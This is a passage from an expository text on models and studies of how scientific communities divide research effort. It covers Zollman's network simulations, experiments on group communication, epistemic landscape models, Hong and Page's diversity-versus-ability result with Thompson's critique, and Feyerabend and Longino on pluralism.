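If Ada had not seen Ben's results, her ignorance would have protected A, the better method. Her estimate of B would have stayed at 0.4, so she would have kept using A despite the bad batch. Further trials would probably have brought her estimate of A back towards 0.5, and she could then have shown Ben a long record of results in A's favour.

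Zollman simulated small groups with three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one more researcher at the centre, who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether all the researchers had identified the better method. The cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also simulated every possible network of up to six researchers and found that, on average, researchers in networks with more connections agreed sooner but were less reliable at identifying the better method.

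### Stubborn researchers and transient diversity

Stronger initial opinions, like poorer communication, can stop researchers from abandoning a method too soon. If Ada starts with α = β = 2 for method A, a batch of 480 successes in 1,000 trials lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.480. If she starts with α = β = 3,000, the same batch lowers it only to 0.497.

Zollman varied the maximum starting value of α and β. Raising it made researchers more stubborn. With a maximum of 1,000, the results were much as before. At about 3,000, the three networks performed almost equally well, and at higher values their order reversed, with the complete network by far the best. Stubborn researchers kept using their favourite methods for a long time, so both methods were tested thoroughly, and in the complete network everyone saw all the evidence. In a cycle, stubborn researchers saw too little evidence to change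 their minds. Many of these groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure.

Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning diversity that lasts long enough to test the alternatives fairly and then gives way to agreement. Either stubbornness or poor communication can produce it, but the two together make it last too long. Kitcher's model leaves out the danger of prolonged disagreement, because everyone in it recognises a success at once.

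Other modellers have found sources of transient diversity with the same drawback. In a 2021 model, Gabriel and O'Connor gave simulated researchers a mild confirmation bias, which made them more likely to take in evidence that fitted their beliefs. These groups found the better method more often than unbiased groups, but a stronger bias split them into camps that never agreed.

Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman instead let researchers sometimes try the method they thought was worse. Cycles earned more than complete networks when researchers seldom did this, but less when they did it often. Researchers who keep testing both methods therefore benefit from seeing all the results.

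### When less communication helps, and what it costs

Zollman's two success rates differ by one part in a thousand. A single researcher would need about two million trials of each method, or 2,000 rounds on each, to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. In their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with many different settings to find out how much its results depend on this choice of success rates.

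They mostly used an earlier version of it from 2007. Here everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B's success rate is either 0.5 + *f* or 0.5 − *f*, and researchers have to work out which. In the simulations B really is the better method. A researcher who sees *s* successes in *n* trials of B uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies the odds that B is better by

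((0.5 + *f*) / (0.5 − *f*))^(2*s* − *n*)

The table applies this formula to a batch of 1,000 trials with an average number of successes. The last column gives Rosenstock and colleagues' results for groups of ten.

| Success rate of method B | Effect of an average batch on the odds that B is better | How much more often the cycle found the better method than the complete network did |
|---|---|---|
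| 0.501 | Multiplies them by 1.008 | The largest difference of the three |
| 0.51 | Multiplies them by 2.2 | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | Multiplies them by about 150 | No difference |

When B's success rate is 0.501, researchers learn almost nothing from one batch, and a run of bad luck can easily outweigh the evidence so far. At 0.525, one batch is usually enough to show which method is better, so it makes no difference who sees it. The cycle's advantage grows with smaller batches and shrinks with larger groups. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, nearly a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

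Rosenstock and colleagues also think that limiting communication is a strange remedy, since it helps only when good evidence is scarce. Researchers could avoid premature agreement by exploring more, being more stubborn, or demanding more data before they accept or reject a theory, while still using all the available evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues criticize only poor communication as a source of transient diversity, and they found that transient diversity was needed in every model they discussed.

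Another limitation is that the effect is strongest when the methods are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. A community that settles on a method with a success rate of 0.499 instead of 0.5 loses one success in every thousand attempts. The difference between ulcer treatments was much larger. Antibiotics cured patients, whereas acid treatments controlled symptoms that returned when the treatment stopped. A modest trial would have detected a difference of that size if anyone had run one.

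Lock-in could still do serious harm if methods improve with use. Zollman's model gives each method a fixed success rate. He defends this assumption as roughly right in many cases, but admits that one success can make others easier or use up the easy applications. Some methods work badly until enough people have developed them, like those with S-shaped return functions in Kitcher's model. Such a method might be clearly worse than a mature rival today but far better after ten years of work. More evidence or a larger community would not keep scientists from abandoning it, because the evidence would correctly show that it is worse now. The bandit models don't cover this case, so their finding that large gaps are easy to detect offers little reassurance here.

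### Experiments with groups of people

Social scientists have tested whether slower communication helps real groups, though in most of their experiments people copy solutions instead of pooling uncertain evidence. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the position with the highest reward. Across the eight networks they compared, the groups in which information spread quickly did better.

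Derex and Boyd (2016) got the opposite result with a different task in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They asked 144 students in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations produced new ingredients, which led to better remedies along two separate lines, A and B. A group could progress beyond the third step only by combining the third ingredient from line A with the third from line B.

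In 12 of the groups, every player saw everyone's results after each of the 72 trials. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials, then individual players made short visits to other pairs. None of the fully connected groups found both key ingredients, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but their remedies stopped improving after only 35 trials on average. Players usually adopted a successful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group kept pursuing the same line of development.

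Derex and Boyd explain that their results conflict with Mason and Watts's because the tasks differ. A player searching a map can jump between any two positions, so a group that has settled on a mediocre spot can still stumble on a better one. In the remedy task, a group that had advanced along one line would have had to accept much lower scores to start on the other. But Derex and Boyd had designed the task so that only a group that pursued both lines could do well. The experiment therefore shows that full communication can stop a group from pursuing both, but not how often real problems have this structure. Derex and Boyd also point out that their players could learn a discovery effortlessly, whereas small isolated groups outside the laboratory may lose skills altogether.

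In the experiment closest to machine learning, Brackbill and Centola recruited 180 data scientists for eight pairs of contests modelled partly on the competition site Kaggle (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, 2020). Contestants chose which of 14 variables to include in a model that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales, so there were 16,384 possible combinations. In each of 15 rounds, they could add a variable, remove one, or copy someone else's whole model. In one contest of each pair, they saw the four best solutions in the entire group. In the other, they saw only the solutions of four fixed neighbours.

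The groups with slower communication won all eight pairs. If the network had made no difference, one side would win all eight in only about one of 128 experiments. On average, the slower groups' best solution was 20% better, and in four of the contests they found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. After the first round, though, the fully connected groups' average solution was 69% better, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the leader. Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but members of the slower groups started from more varied models and together tried 36% more distinct solutions.

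Eight wins out of eight is strong evidence, but only about people who search as these contestants had to. They could change their models only in small steps, and the software undid any change that made a model worse. A contestant couldn't pass through a worse model on the way to a better one, except by copying a colleague. Working data scientists can accept a worse model for a while, and Brackbill and Centola say that relaxing such conditions has produced conflicting results in the past. But in their own simulations, the slower networks still did better when people sometimes moved at random to worse solutions.

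How people copy matters as much as how they are connected. In the simulations of *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), either well-connected or sparsely connected groups could perform better, depending on the copying rule. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, explains that well-connected groups do better when members adopt the solution that most of their contacts propose, while groups with fewer connections do better when members copy the most successful person. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021) similarly found, in simulations of tasks like Derex and Boyd's, that the network that performed best under some conditions could be the worst under others.

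A newer model, described in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), separates copying from collaboration, in which people combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none of them would have reached alone. In this model, groups whose members only copy often do worse than people who work independently. Slow networks are better for groups that mostly copy, and fast ones for groups that mostly collaborate. The order of the two activities also matters, because early copying is what makes people conform too soon. When simulated groups spent at least one of ten rounds collaborating before they began to copy, the fully connected network's best and average solutions were both better than those of a chain in which people were linked only to their immediate neighbors.

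These results fit Kummerfeld and Zollman's finding that full communication helps when people keep exploring. But the experiments do not test Zollman's original mechanism, because contestants saw accurate scores and were not misled about the alternatives. The slower groups gained because fewer people abandoned their own lines of work for a good solution found early.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

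Evidence from real research communities points to a cause of entrenchment that the network models omit. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They defined a small subfield around each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, using text and subject keywords to find related papers. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

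After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In a working-paper version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6% on average. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier work than the existing researchers did, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

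These subfields were probably not just due for renewal, because until the star's death they had followed similar paths to the subfields of stars who lived. It is harder to tell whether the newcomers' ideas were better than the star's, because citations measure attention, and new approaches may attract attention whether or not they are right. The subfields are also small and specific to the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where teams are very large.

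The newcomers seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because the prospect of challenging a leading figure deterred them, not because evidence had misled them. They had other ideas to offer, and Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Most of the new entry came in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. The star's collaborators could prolong the effect. Fewer outsiders entered when those collaborators held positions from which they could limit access to funding or publication, and there were signs of the same pattern where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group or relied on a narrow set of techniques.

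## Searching among many approaches, and whether variety beats ability

Kitcher's chemists and Zollman's researchers choose between two methods they already know about. Most fields have far more possible approaches than researchers, and nobody knows what most of those approaches would yield. Modellers represent this as an epistemic landscape, in which each approach is a point and its height is the value of what it would yield. Similar approaches lie close together. Researchers move around the landscape and know the heights of only the points that they or their colleagues have visited.

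Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) point out in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that communities can vary in two ways on such a landscape. Researchers can work on different approaches, or they can use different rules for choosing an approach. They can also all use the same rule and still work on different approaches, as Kitcher's prize-seekers did when they divided themselves between the two methods.

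### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, tried to show that a community does better when its members choose by different rules. Their landscape is a 101-by-101 grid whose opposite edges join up, which gives 10,201 approaches. Each approach combines a research question, instruments, a way of analysing the data and background theories. Most approaches are worthless, but two hills of valuable ones rise from the flat ground. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and move one square at a time by one of three rules:

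- Controls ignore their colleagues. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and turn in a random direction when it falls.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to the highest one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited square.
- Mavericks move to squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if their last step took them downhill.

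Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but half of those successful runs took more than 2,500 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers found them in only 12% of runs.

Weisberg and Muldoon also measured what share of the valuable approaches a community had visited. A community of 400 followers visited 17%. Adding ten mavericks raised the share to 28%, which seemed too large a gain for ten people to have made alone. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that mixing the two is the best way to divide the work.

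In Weisberg and Muldoon's own results, however, 400 mavericks with no followers visited 90% of the valuable approaches within 200 rounds. Weisberg and Muldoon argued that mavericks need more resources because they can't borrow their colleagues' techniques and equipment. That is plausible, but the model doesn't include these extra resources, so it can't show how large they would have to be before a community needed followers.

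The benefit to followers came from a programming error. Alexander and colleagues examined the code and found that followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, when the rule required it to be higher. On flat ground, the only visited square next to a lone follower was usually the one it had just left, so it went back and forth between two squares for the rest of the run. Mavericks appeared to stimulate followers because they released some of them from this loop. A different error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

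With both errors corrected, the controls outperformed the mavericks. In communities of 100, controls had visited 67% of the valuable approaches after 200 rounds, mavericks 37% and followers 23%. Mavericks also no longer helped followers. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks to 100 followers, the share that the followers visited fell slightly, from 23% to 21%. The community as a whole visited more of the valuable approaches only because of the mavericks' own discoveries.

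The corrected results do not imply that scientists should ignore one another. Alexander and colleagues also simulated a "swarm" whose members steer away from colleagues who come too close and occasionally guess the direction of the nearest peak. A swarm of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 41 for controls and 54 for mavericks. The lucky guesses make this comparison a little unfair, but the swarm shows that a community can spread out over many approaches when everyone follows the same rule.

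### Explorers and extractors

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that Weisberg and Muldoon failed to show a benefit from mixed rules because their scientists behave implausibly. Followers spend much of their time repeating others' work, which earns nothing in the model. Real followers seldom do this. The economist John Hicks, for example, followed John Maynard Keynes's lead without repeating the work in Keynes's *General Theory*. The model's scientists are also extremely short-sighted, because they know only about the squares next to their own. If a round lasts two months, they are unaware of research they could be doing themselves in four months.

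In Thoma's model, everyone avoids repetition. Explorers move to the unvisited approach that is farthest from other people's work. If nobody has worked nearby, they climb like controls. Extractors move to the unvisited approach closest to the best discovery that someone else has made. Thoma also varied the distance over which scientists can see and move. An earlier draft, Thoma's *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (2013), gives the share of the landscape's total value that groups of 40 had found after 50 rounds:

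| How far scientists can see and move | All extractors | Mixed group | All explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring squares only | 1.4% | 8.3% (half explorers) | 14.9% |
| Ten squares | 24.9% | 42.3% (40% explorers) | 19.7% |

Mixed groups did best at every stage once scientists could see and move at least three squares. Explorers found the hills, and extractors then worked through the valuable approaches around them. Thoma cautions that this cooperation breaks down when scientists know too little about distant work or can't change direction easily. Extractors then seldom learn of the explorers' successes, and a group of only explorers makes faster progress.

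With unlimited movement, mixed groups still did best, but after 300 rounds even the best of them had found only 79% of the value, while groups with a range of ten had found nearly all of it. The extractors with no limit on their range had all moved to the higher hill and neglected the lower one, much as Kitcher's chemists crowded onto the better method.

At a range of ten, extractors also found more than four times as much value per move as explorers did. A scientist who cared only about making valuable discoveries would therefore choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may lead enough people to explore. Kitcher similarly argues that a desire for fame can help a community.

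Thoma's result is better supported than Weisberg and Muldoon's, and it also holds with three or four hills. But these hills are smooth, so a scientist who reaches the edge of one can get to the top by always going up, and the only serious mistake is to climb the wrong hill. On many real problems, an approach may be poor even when no small change can improve it.

### Landscapes with many peaks

Theoretical biologists developed a more rugged landscape, the NK landscape, in the 1980s to study how genes work together. Each approach consists of *N* yes-or-no choices, *b*₁ to *b_N*. Each choice contributes an amount that depends on that choice and on *K* others. The value of the whole approach is the average contribution:

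*F* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*bᵢ* and *K* other choices)

Modellers usually draw each possible contribution at random between 0 and 1. If *K* is 0, the choices are independent, so researchers can improve them one at a time and always reach the single peak. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing any choice alters every contribution, and the value of one approach doesn't help predict the values of its neighbours. With *K* in between, the landscape has many peaks, but similar approaches tend to have similar values.

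Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to replace its microscope, its stain and its software, so *N* is 3. Let *K* be 1, so the microscope's contribution depends on the stain, the stain's on the software, and the software's on the microscope. To keep the example small, all three contributions follow the same table.

| This item | The item it depends on | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 |
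| Old | New | 0.3 |
| New | Old | 0.2 |
| New | New | 0.9 |

Ada's laboratory has three old items and a value of 0.6. Whichever one she replaces, the value falls to (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3, or 0.37, so she changes it back. With two new items the value would be (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3, or 0.47, and with three it would be 0.9. Her laboratory is on a local peak, which means that no single change improves it, although replacing all three items would.

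Ben has two new items and a value of 0.47, but he is one change away from 0.9. If he copies Ada because her results are better, neither of them will find the best approach. If he instead tries one change at random in each round and keeps it only when it helps, he has an 87% chance of finding the best approach within five rounds. Ada can then copy his whole laboratory, but copying only his last change would lower her value to 0.37, because she would have one new item among her old ones.

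Ada's difficulty with copying a single change also occurs in larger simulations. Alexander and colleagues let simulated scientists adopt any single change that had worked for a colleague. When neighbouring approaches had unrelated values, copying made no difference to how well the scientists did in the end, and Alexander and colleagues warn that it can do harm. When neighbouring values were closely related, on a landscape with *N* = 96 and *K* = 4, copying cut the average search from 998 steps to 278. They conclude that the benefit of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which real scientists rarely know.

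### Copying something better instead of the best

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated networks of people searching NK landscapes. People periodically copied their neighbours' best solution in full. Otherwise they altered one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. According to Wu's *Better than Best* (2023), groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but more accurately.

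Zollman's networks produced the same trade-off, but there unlucky results could mislead people. Lazer and Friedman's model has no such results, and people go wrong in it, as in Brackbill and Centola's contests, by leaving their own part of the landscape before they reach its peak.

Wu found a way to keep this variety without limiting communication. She compared two communities of 100 simulated scientists. Each solution was a set of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there were more than a million possible solutions. Scientists in the first community copied the best solution among their neighbours, while those in the second copied a randomly chosen neighbour whose solution was better than their own. The first community was ahead early on, but the second usually reached a better final solution. Adding connections between scientists made the first community's final solution much worse and hardly affected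 the second's.

The advantage was less reliable when people copied in every round. It appeared in all the settings where they copied less often, but in only about three-quarters of the settings overall. Wu explains the exceptions with a simple case. Suppose *C* is a slightly better solution than *B*, and the peak near *C* is higher than the peak near *B*. If everyone copies the best solution, they all gather at *C* and eventually find the higher peak. If they copy any solution better than their own, some go to *B*. If those at *B* reach their peak first, the others may abandon *C* for it too soon, so people need time to improve what they have copied before they copy again.

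Individuals have little reason to follow the rule that is better for the group. When Wu mixed the two kinds of scientist, all ended up with the same solution, but those who copied the best had better solutions in the early rounds. They benefited from the others' exploration without contributing as much to it. Wu suggests that funders could compensate by supporting exploratory work.

Variety can also survive between groups when each group is uniform. In the simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), mixing people with different abilities worked best. Grouping people who knew the same things worked best in the long run, because it preserved the differences between parts of the network.

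### Hong and Page's simulation

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a randomly selected team can do better than a team of the best individuals. Page later summarized the result as "diversity trumps ability", and people have cited it to support policies on university admissions, hiring and research teams.

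Their simulation uses a ring of 2,000 solutions, each with a random value. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5. Starting from solution 112, this solver looks 12 places ahead, at solution 124, and moves there if its value is higher. It next looks 4 places ahead, then 5, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. In a team, each member continues from where the previous one got stuck, until no member can improve the solution. Unlike some ensembles of predictive models, the team doesn't average its members' answers.

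Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best solvers with a team of ten random ones and found that the random team did better. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using 1,000 landscapes with values from 1 to 100, teams of nine, and step lengths of up to 12. The random teams averaged 94.82 and the teams of the best solvers averaged 92.53. The gap is small, but the random team won on 97.6% of the landscapes.

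Teams of the best solvers lose to random teams because their members are too alike. On one landscape, the nine best solvers all used the step lengths 4 and 12, and had only five step lengths among them. The best teams that Grim and colleagues list for ten landscapes have between four and seven of the 12 possible step lengths, while a random team of nine has 11 on average. A team gets stuck only where none of its step lengths leads higher, so a team with more step lengths gets stuck in fewer places.

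### The theorem and Thompson's objections

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It concerns a finite set of solutions, each with a value *V*, and a single best solution *x*\*. A problem solver is a function *φ* that takes a starting solution *x* to the solution *φ*(*x*) where the solver stops. Solvers never make a solution worse, and a second turn by the same solver changes nothing:

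*V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*) and *φ*(*φ*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*)

The pool of solvers must also meet three conditions:

- No solver reaches *x*\* from every starting point.
- From every solution except *x*\*, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed and every solver having some chance of selection. The theorem is that, with probability 1, there are numbers *N* and *N*₁ such that *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers do better than the *N*₁ best individuals among *N* drawn solvers.

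In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrates the proof with a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws choose the random team, which almost certainly contains all six solvers, since the chance of missing one is less than one in a thousand. The other team is the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws, which will be 50 copies of the top solver. By assumption, 50 copies get stuck exactly where one does, whereas all six solvers together never get stuck, so the random team wins.

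Thompson objects that this is little more than a restatement of the conditions. The theorem compares the entire pool with clones of one member. An employer hiring 50 people from thousands of applicants has no clones to choose, and the theorem implies nothing about a team that contains only part of the pool.

Thompson also found a mistake in the original version of the second condition. It required only that some solver would move away from each solution, but that move could lead to another solution of equal value. Her counterexample has four solutions, two of them equally good, and a pool of solvers that meets all the conditions but cannot beat its own best member. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

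Even the corrected theorem doesn't explain the simulation, because the simulation breaks the second condition. With step lengths of up to 20, every solver gets stuck at the second-best solution unless the best one lies within the next 20 places. On a random ring of 2,000 solutions, the best one is that close only about 1% of the time. The simulation also limits ability artificially, since a solver that checked all 2,000 solutions would always find the best one and no team could beat it.

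Thompson's last objection is that the random team benefits from randomness, not diversity. Hong and Page measured a team's diversity by comparing its members' lists position by position. Thompson built teams of ten with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She adds that the measure could just as well be called "hostility", since it counts disagreements.

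This objection is weaker than the others, because the measure is a poor guide to how differently a team searches. It counts the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Ten solvers with the lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) would get the maximum score with only ten of the 20 possible step lengths, while ten random solvers have 16 on average. Thompson's result may therefore show only that her teams had less of the kind of variety that matters. Grim and colleagues report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

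They also describe two replies. In 2015 Page showed that the problem with ties was easy to fix, and in 2017 Kuehn argued that Thompson's remaining objections did not seriously affect how political theorists use the result. Even with these replies, the theorem is little help in deciding whom to hire. The case for "diversity trumps ability" depends on the simulation, which others have replicated but which represents a very particular kind of problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

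### When experts win

Grim and colleagues accept the simulation's result but deny that the losing team consisted of experts. All the values on Hong and Page's ring are random, so a list of steps that does well on one landscape has no particular advantage on the next. Over 100 landscapes, each of the 12 step lengths turned up among the best solvers about equally often. The best solvers on a particular landscape were the luckiest ones. A real expert should do well on new problems of the same kind. For example, someone who is good at judging the fuel economy of one year's cars should also be good at judging the next year's.

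To represent expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes so that nearby solutions had similar values. Some solvers then did well across landscapes of the same smoothness, and teams of these experts typically beat more diverse teams. The outcome also depended on how team members worked together and how many step lengths were available.

So a team of experts is the better choice when problems are similar enough for past success to predict future success. A varied team is better when past success is mostly luck, or when the top performers all get stuck in the same places. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a related pattern in research on groups, where diversity has mattered more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, while ability has tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *Network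 structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that studies of groups have found both good and bad effects of diversity. These models would predict such mixed results if the studies used different kinds of task.

### Conditions for a benefit

Variety helps a community search when three conditions hold:

- **The problem has many peaks.** On a single smooth hill, everyone who keeps climbing reaches the same top, so a varied group can at most get there sooner.
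- **The searchers get stuck in different places.** Different rules of search can bring this about, as in Hong and Page's relay. Different starting points can do so too, since Wu's more successful community all used one rule. Two methods that fail to improve on the same solutions are no better than one, whatever their other differences.
- **People can recognise a better answer when someone finds it.** Nearly all these models assume that everyone sees the true value of an approach. Alexander and colleagues point out that if scientists sometimes published a wrong value, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time, because they avoid places that others have already visited. Palmer's stain gave gastroenterologists a wrong value of this kind. Recognition may also become harder as a group grows: *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems on which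 it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right.

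## How rival approaches expose hidden assumptions

The simulated researchers in the search models look in different places, but they all judge approaches by the same score, which is correct. Real researchers judge their results using assumptions they may never have stated. If they all share a false assumption, more searching won't reveal the mistake, but people who start from different assumptions might.

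### Hearing opponents

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that the accepted opinion may be false, and that people need opponents even when they are right. Someone who can't explain why a rival view is wrong has no good grounds for preferring their own. In science, for example, chemists who believe in oxygen need to know why phlogiston isn't the right explanation of the same facts. Mill exempts mathematics, where he thinks all the arguments are on one side.

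Mill wants people to hear objections from those who believe them, because teachers who present a case only to refute it don't do it justice. Where there are no opponents, he thinks people should imagine the best case a devil's advocate could make. He adds that the most common kind of dispute is one in which each side has part of the truth.

Mill welcomes growing agreement on true doctrines, and still wants teachers to find some substitute for the opponents who have disappeared. His argument supports listening to dissenters and training people in criticism, but it gives chemists no reason to keep researching phlogiston once they know what is wrong with it.

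### Evidence that depends on a rival theory

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argues in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists can find some of the evidence against a theory only with the help of a rival theory.

Scientists often expect a new theory to agree with the ones they already accept. Feyerabend objects that this expectation favours whichever theory came first. Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, while Newton's theory implies that the acceleration decreases with height, by about three parts in ten million per metre. Nobody in Newton's day could measure a difference that small, so the same observations supported both. A physicist who insisted on agreement with Galileo would have rejected Newton's theory without any evidence against it.

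Feyerabend rejects the view that new theories are a distraction until new facts cause trouble for the old one, because it assumes that scientists can find those facts without an alternative theory. His main counterexample, first published in 1962, is Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid.

The second law of thermodynamics, as most physicists then understood it, rules out a machine that keeps doing work by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A Brownian particle does this, since it keeps pushing through a liquid powered only by the liquid's heat. To show the violation directly, an experimenter would have to track the particle's exact path, calculate how much energy it spends against the liquid's resistance, and show that the liquid loses the same amount of heat. Feyerabend argues that no instrument could measure the path or the heat precisely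 enough.

In 1905 Albert Einstein made a different test possible. He used the kinetic theory, according to which heat is the motion of molecules, to calculate how far a particle should drift. Along any one direction, the average squared distance from the starting point after time *t* is

⟨*x*²⟩ = *kTt* / (3π*ηr*)

Here *T* is the absolute temperature, *η* the liquid's viscosity, *r* the particle's radius and *k* Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. In water at room temperature, a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically drift about seven thousandths of a millimetre in a minute, which an experimenter can check with a microscope and a clock. Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions between 1908 and 1911, and physicists came to accept that the old second law was reliable only for systems large enough to make such fluctuations negligible.

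Before Einstein, people studying Brownian motion had measured the wrong quantity. In 1900 Felix Exner estimated the particles' speed and found it far too low for molecules to be the cause. Einstein explained that an observer can't see the zigzags a particle makes in a very short time, so the apparent speed isn't a real property of its motion.

The philosopher Ronald Laymon objected in 1977 that physicists could have recognised the conflict between Brownian motion and the second law of thermodynamics without a rival theory. From 1888 Louis-Georges Gouy had ruled out one outside cause of the motion after another and concluded that it contradicted the law. S. G. Couvalis replied in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) that Gouy's work could not refute the law, because the particles might have been drawing on an unknown source of energy. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy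 and Anomalies* (2006), point out that Gouy reached his conclusion before X-rays were discovered, that he was a fervent atomist, and that his experiments failed to convince physicists who rejected atoms.

Gouy was an atomist, which suggests that the kinetic theory helped him see the conflict, but not that he needed it. Feyerabend admits that nobody knows whether physicists would have noticed the importance of Brownian motion without the kinetic theory. He also overstates the difficulty of a direct test. In 2010 physicists at the University of Texas measured the instantaneous velocity of a tiny glass bead in air, though they did not measure the heat it exchanged. Tambolo (2015) reports that most commentators have doubted Feyerabend's argument. The example does support the weaker claim that a rival theory can replace a hopeless measurement with an easy one.

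Even the weaker claim raises a difficulty for part of Kuhn's view. Kuhn wanted scientists to differ when choosing between theories, but he thought they should normally work within a single framework, and that this work would eventually reveal the problems the framework can't solve. *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy* (Bschir, 2024) describes how Feyerabend developed his pluralism partly in letters to Kuhn about this idea. If some problems are visible only from outside a framework, scientists who wait for problems to appear before considering alternatives may wait too long.

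### Assumptions that everyone shares

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones drive such behaviour and don't merely respond to it. Researchers usually leave these assumptions unstated. Colleagues may notice an assumption that only one person holds, but if they all share it, nobody questions it, and it may even gain authority by surviving what looks like thorough criticism.

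Longino's remedy is criticism from different points of view. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets four conditions for it to work:

- The community has recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its members respond to criticism, so that their beliefs change over time.
- They share public standards, which critics can appeal to and can also challenge.
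- They treat one another as intellectual equals, so that agreement doesn't come from power or from excluding dissenters.

Palmer's ulcer study suggests how the second condition can fail, since he cited the warning about his kind of stain but used it anyway.

A community can meet all four conditions and still share a false assumption, so Longino also asks it to listen to outsiders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, people's circumstances affect what information they can get and the terms in which they describe it. An outsider may notice something that insiders miss. But the outsiders who would notice a particular assumption may live too far away or not have been born yet, so Longino regards even well-tested assumptions as provisional. She lets researchers keep an assumption after a critic shows that it lacks firm support,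 as long as they admit this and become less confident in it.

### Female behaviour in primatology

The standard example of such criticism comes from the study of monkeys and apes. In the 1950s and 1960s, influential Western accounts of baboon society centred on adult males, whose ranking supposedly held the troop together. Many biologists also relied on Angus Bateman's 1948 study of fruit flies. It concluded that mating with more partners gives males more offspring but adds few for females, so males compete for mates while females are more reluctant to mate.

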